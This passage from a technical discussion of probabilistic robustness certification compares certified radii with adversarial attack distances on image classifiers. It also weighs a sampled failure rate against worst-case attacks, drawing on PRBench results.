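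The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance in which images were chosen. If each coefficient came from about 50 images, a measured 0.79 would be consistent with true values from roughly 0.66 to 0.88, and a measured 0 with values from −0.28 to 0.28. The difference between the two sampling algorithms is also unlikely to explain it, because both estimate the same p and the radius changes only slowly with the threshold.

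The correlation between certified radii and attack distances could depend heavily on the norm. If the boundary is flat, uniform noise crosses it at a rate that depends almost entirely on the boundary's ℓ2 distance from the image, so ℓ2 attack distances should correlate almost perfectly with certified radii. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack distance also depends on how many values influence the label. Suppose two CIFAR-sized images are equally far from their boundaries in the ℓ2 norm, but all 3,072 values influence the label equally in the first image and only 100 do in the second. Their certified radii are about the same, but the attacker has to change each value 5.5 times as much in the second image. If the number of influential values varies widely across images on a network, certified radii will correlate poorly with ℓ∞ attack distances even if both measurements are accurate.

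The gap between the certified radius and the attack distance also grows with the size of the picture. With a flat boundary, equal influence of all values and a threshold of 1%, the certified radius is 21 times the ℓ∞ attack distance on MNIST, 41 times on SVHN and 289 times on ImageNet. If an attacker can change the classification of an ImageNet picture by altering each value by 0.001, the certified radius would be 0.29, a noise level that badly degrades the picture. The boundary would have to stay flat over that whole range for one distance to predict the other. This fits Li and colleagues' finding of strong correlations on small pictures and none on large ones, but it does not explain the correlation of 0.79 on ImageNet.

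Some sets of images may also have varied more than others. If the correlation is 0.8 over a wide range of attack distances, it would be about 0.13 among images with a tenth of that spread. Ordinary ImageNet networks are so easy to attack that a search with coarse steps may record nearly the same distance for every image. A few unusual images can instead raise the correlation. If 49 images show no relation and one lies ten standard deviations above the rest on both measures, the correlation over all 50 is 0.67.

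The choice of attack also matters, because attacks can overstate the distance. The tail-risk network in PRBench partly resisted PGD but did not resist the Carlini–Wagner attack at all, so the two attacks would give very different distances for it. Running both sampling tools on the same images and networks, with several attacks and in both norms, would show which of these explanations is right. Rank correlations would also help, since one extreme image has little influence on them.

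Even a correlation of 0.86 would only help to rank images. If every attack distance were a hundred times smaller, the network would be far easier to attack, but the correlation would still be 0.86. A developer could use the ranking to decide which images to examine first, but a large certified radius wouldn't show that any particular image is safe.

### An attacker who keeps trying

So far, the attacker has used gradients. Suppose instead that an attacker can only submit randomly perturbed pictures and see whether the label changes. If p is 0.001, each try almost certainly fails. After n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

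1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.001, an attacker who makes 1,000 random draws has a 63% chance of finding at least one violation. The chance reaches 50% after 693 draws and 99% after 4,603. A tester also needs 4,603 draws, all without a violation, to certify with 99% confidence that p is at most 0.001, because both calculations use the probability that a run of draws includes at least one violation. A tester who can make enough draws for the certificate should assume that an attacker can make as many.

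If each randomly perturbed input has a probability p = 0.1% of being misclassified, whether an attacker can exploit this by trying repeatedly depends on the system. A filter that blocks forbidden images is of little use if a person can resubmit the same picture a thousand times with new random noise. A system that locks an account after five failures limits the attacker to a 0.5% chance per account, so the attacker needs many accounts. A lower p also helps, since at p = 10⁻⁹ an attacker would need about 4.6 billion tries for a 99% chance of success.

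But an attacker can choose a different distribution. On the two-pixel picture, switching from independent uniform noise to random jumps of the full 0.1 cuts the average number of tries from 200 to 4. The certificate for uniform noise is still correct, but it no longer predicts how many tries the attacker needs.

On real networks, an attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need to try random perturbations. PRBench's normally trained ResNet-18 usually keeps its label through 100 random draws, but PGD, a gradient-based attack, changes the label in 20 steps. Keeping the weights secret doesn't force an attacker to rely on random draws either, because an attacker who sees only the class scores could search for violating images with the same splitting method that testers use for rare violations.

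### When p is the right measure

There is a case for measuring p even if a low p doesn't stop attackers. Webb and colleagues, Zhao, and Levy and Katz all start from the idea of an acceptable level of risk. Rain, vibration and sensor noise aren't aimed at the network's weak points, so a failure rate describes their effect directly. Zhang and colleagues share this view, and say it is more realistic to manage the risk that remains in a network with adversarial examples.

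PRBench's results support using estimates of probabilistic robustness where noise is the only concern. Under uniform noise of radius 0.12, the normally trained ResNet-18 keeps 47% of its labels, the one trained on uniform noise keeps 70%, and the one trained on Gaussian noise keeps 85%. An attack test would give no useful guidance here, because networks trained in these ways have almost no accuracy under strong attacks.

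*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) raises objections to assurance based on sampled inputs. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, and inputs close to it have adversarial examples. A clean sample can show that such inputs are rare in the distribution it came from, but not that none exist. An attacker who can choose the input as well as the perturbation will look for them.

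Worst-case methods don't fully protect against attackers either. Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because even an altered image can get a certificate. A proof for one radius also doesn't cover larger changes or changes of another kind, such as a sticker on a road sign. Networks trained to resist attacks still fail often. For example, PRBench's PGD-trained ResNet-18 mislabels about 45% of the CIFAR-10 images it originally labelled correctly when AutoAttack alters them.

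Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety-critical applications may put more weight on resistance to attack and consumer products more on clean accuracy. But whether anyone is trying to cause a failure seems to matter more to this choice than how severe the failure would be. For example, a network inside a sealed industrial machine may be safety-critical but never be attacked, while attackers constantly target spam filters.

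Many systems meet both. If a share a of inputs comes from attackers who succeed with probability s, and the rest carry ordinary noise, the failure rate is

(1 − a)p + a·s

If attackers always succeed, one attacked input in a thousand doubles the failure rate when p is 0.1%, and one in a million doubles it when p is one in a million. The lower the certified p, the more confident the operator has to be that nobody is choosing the perturbations.
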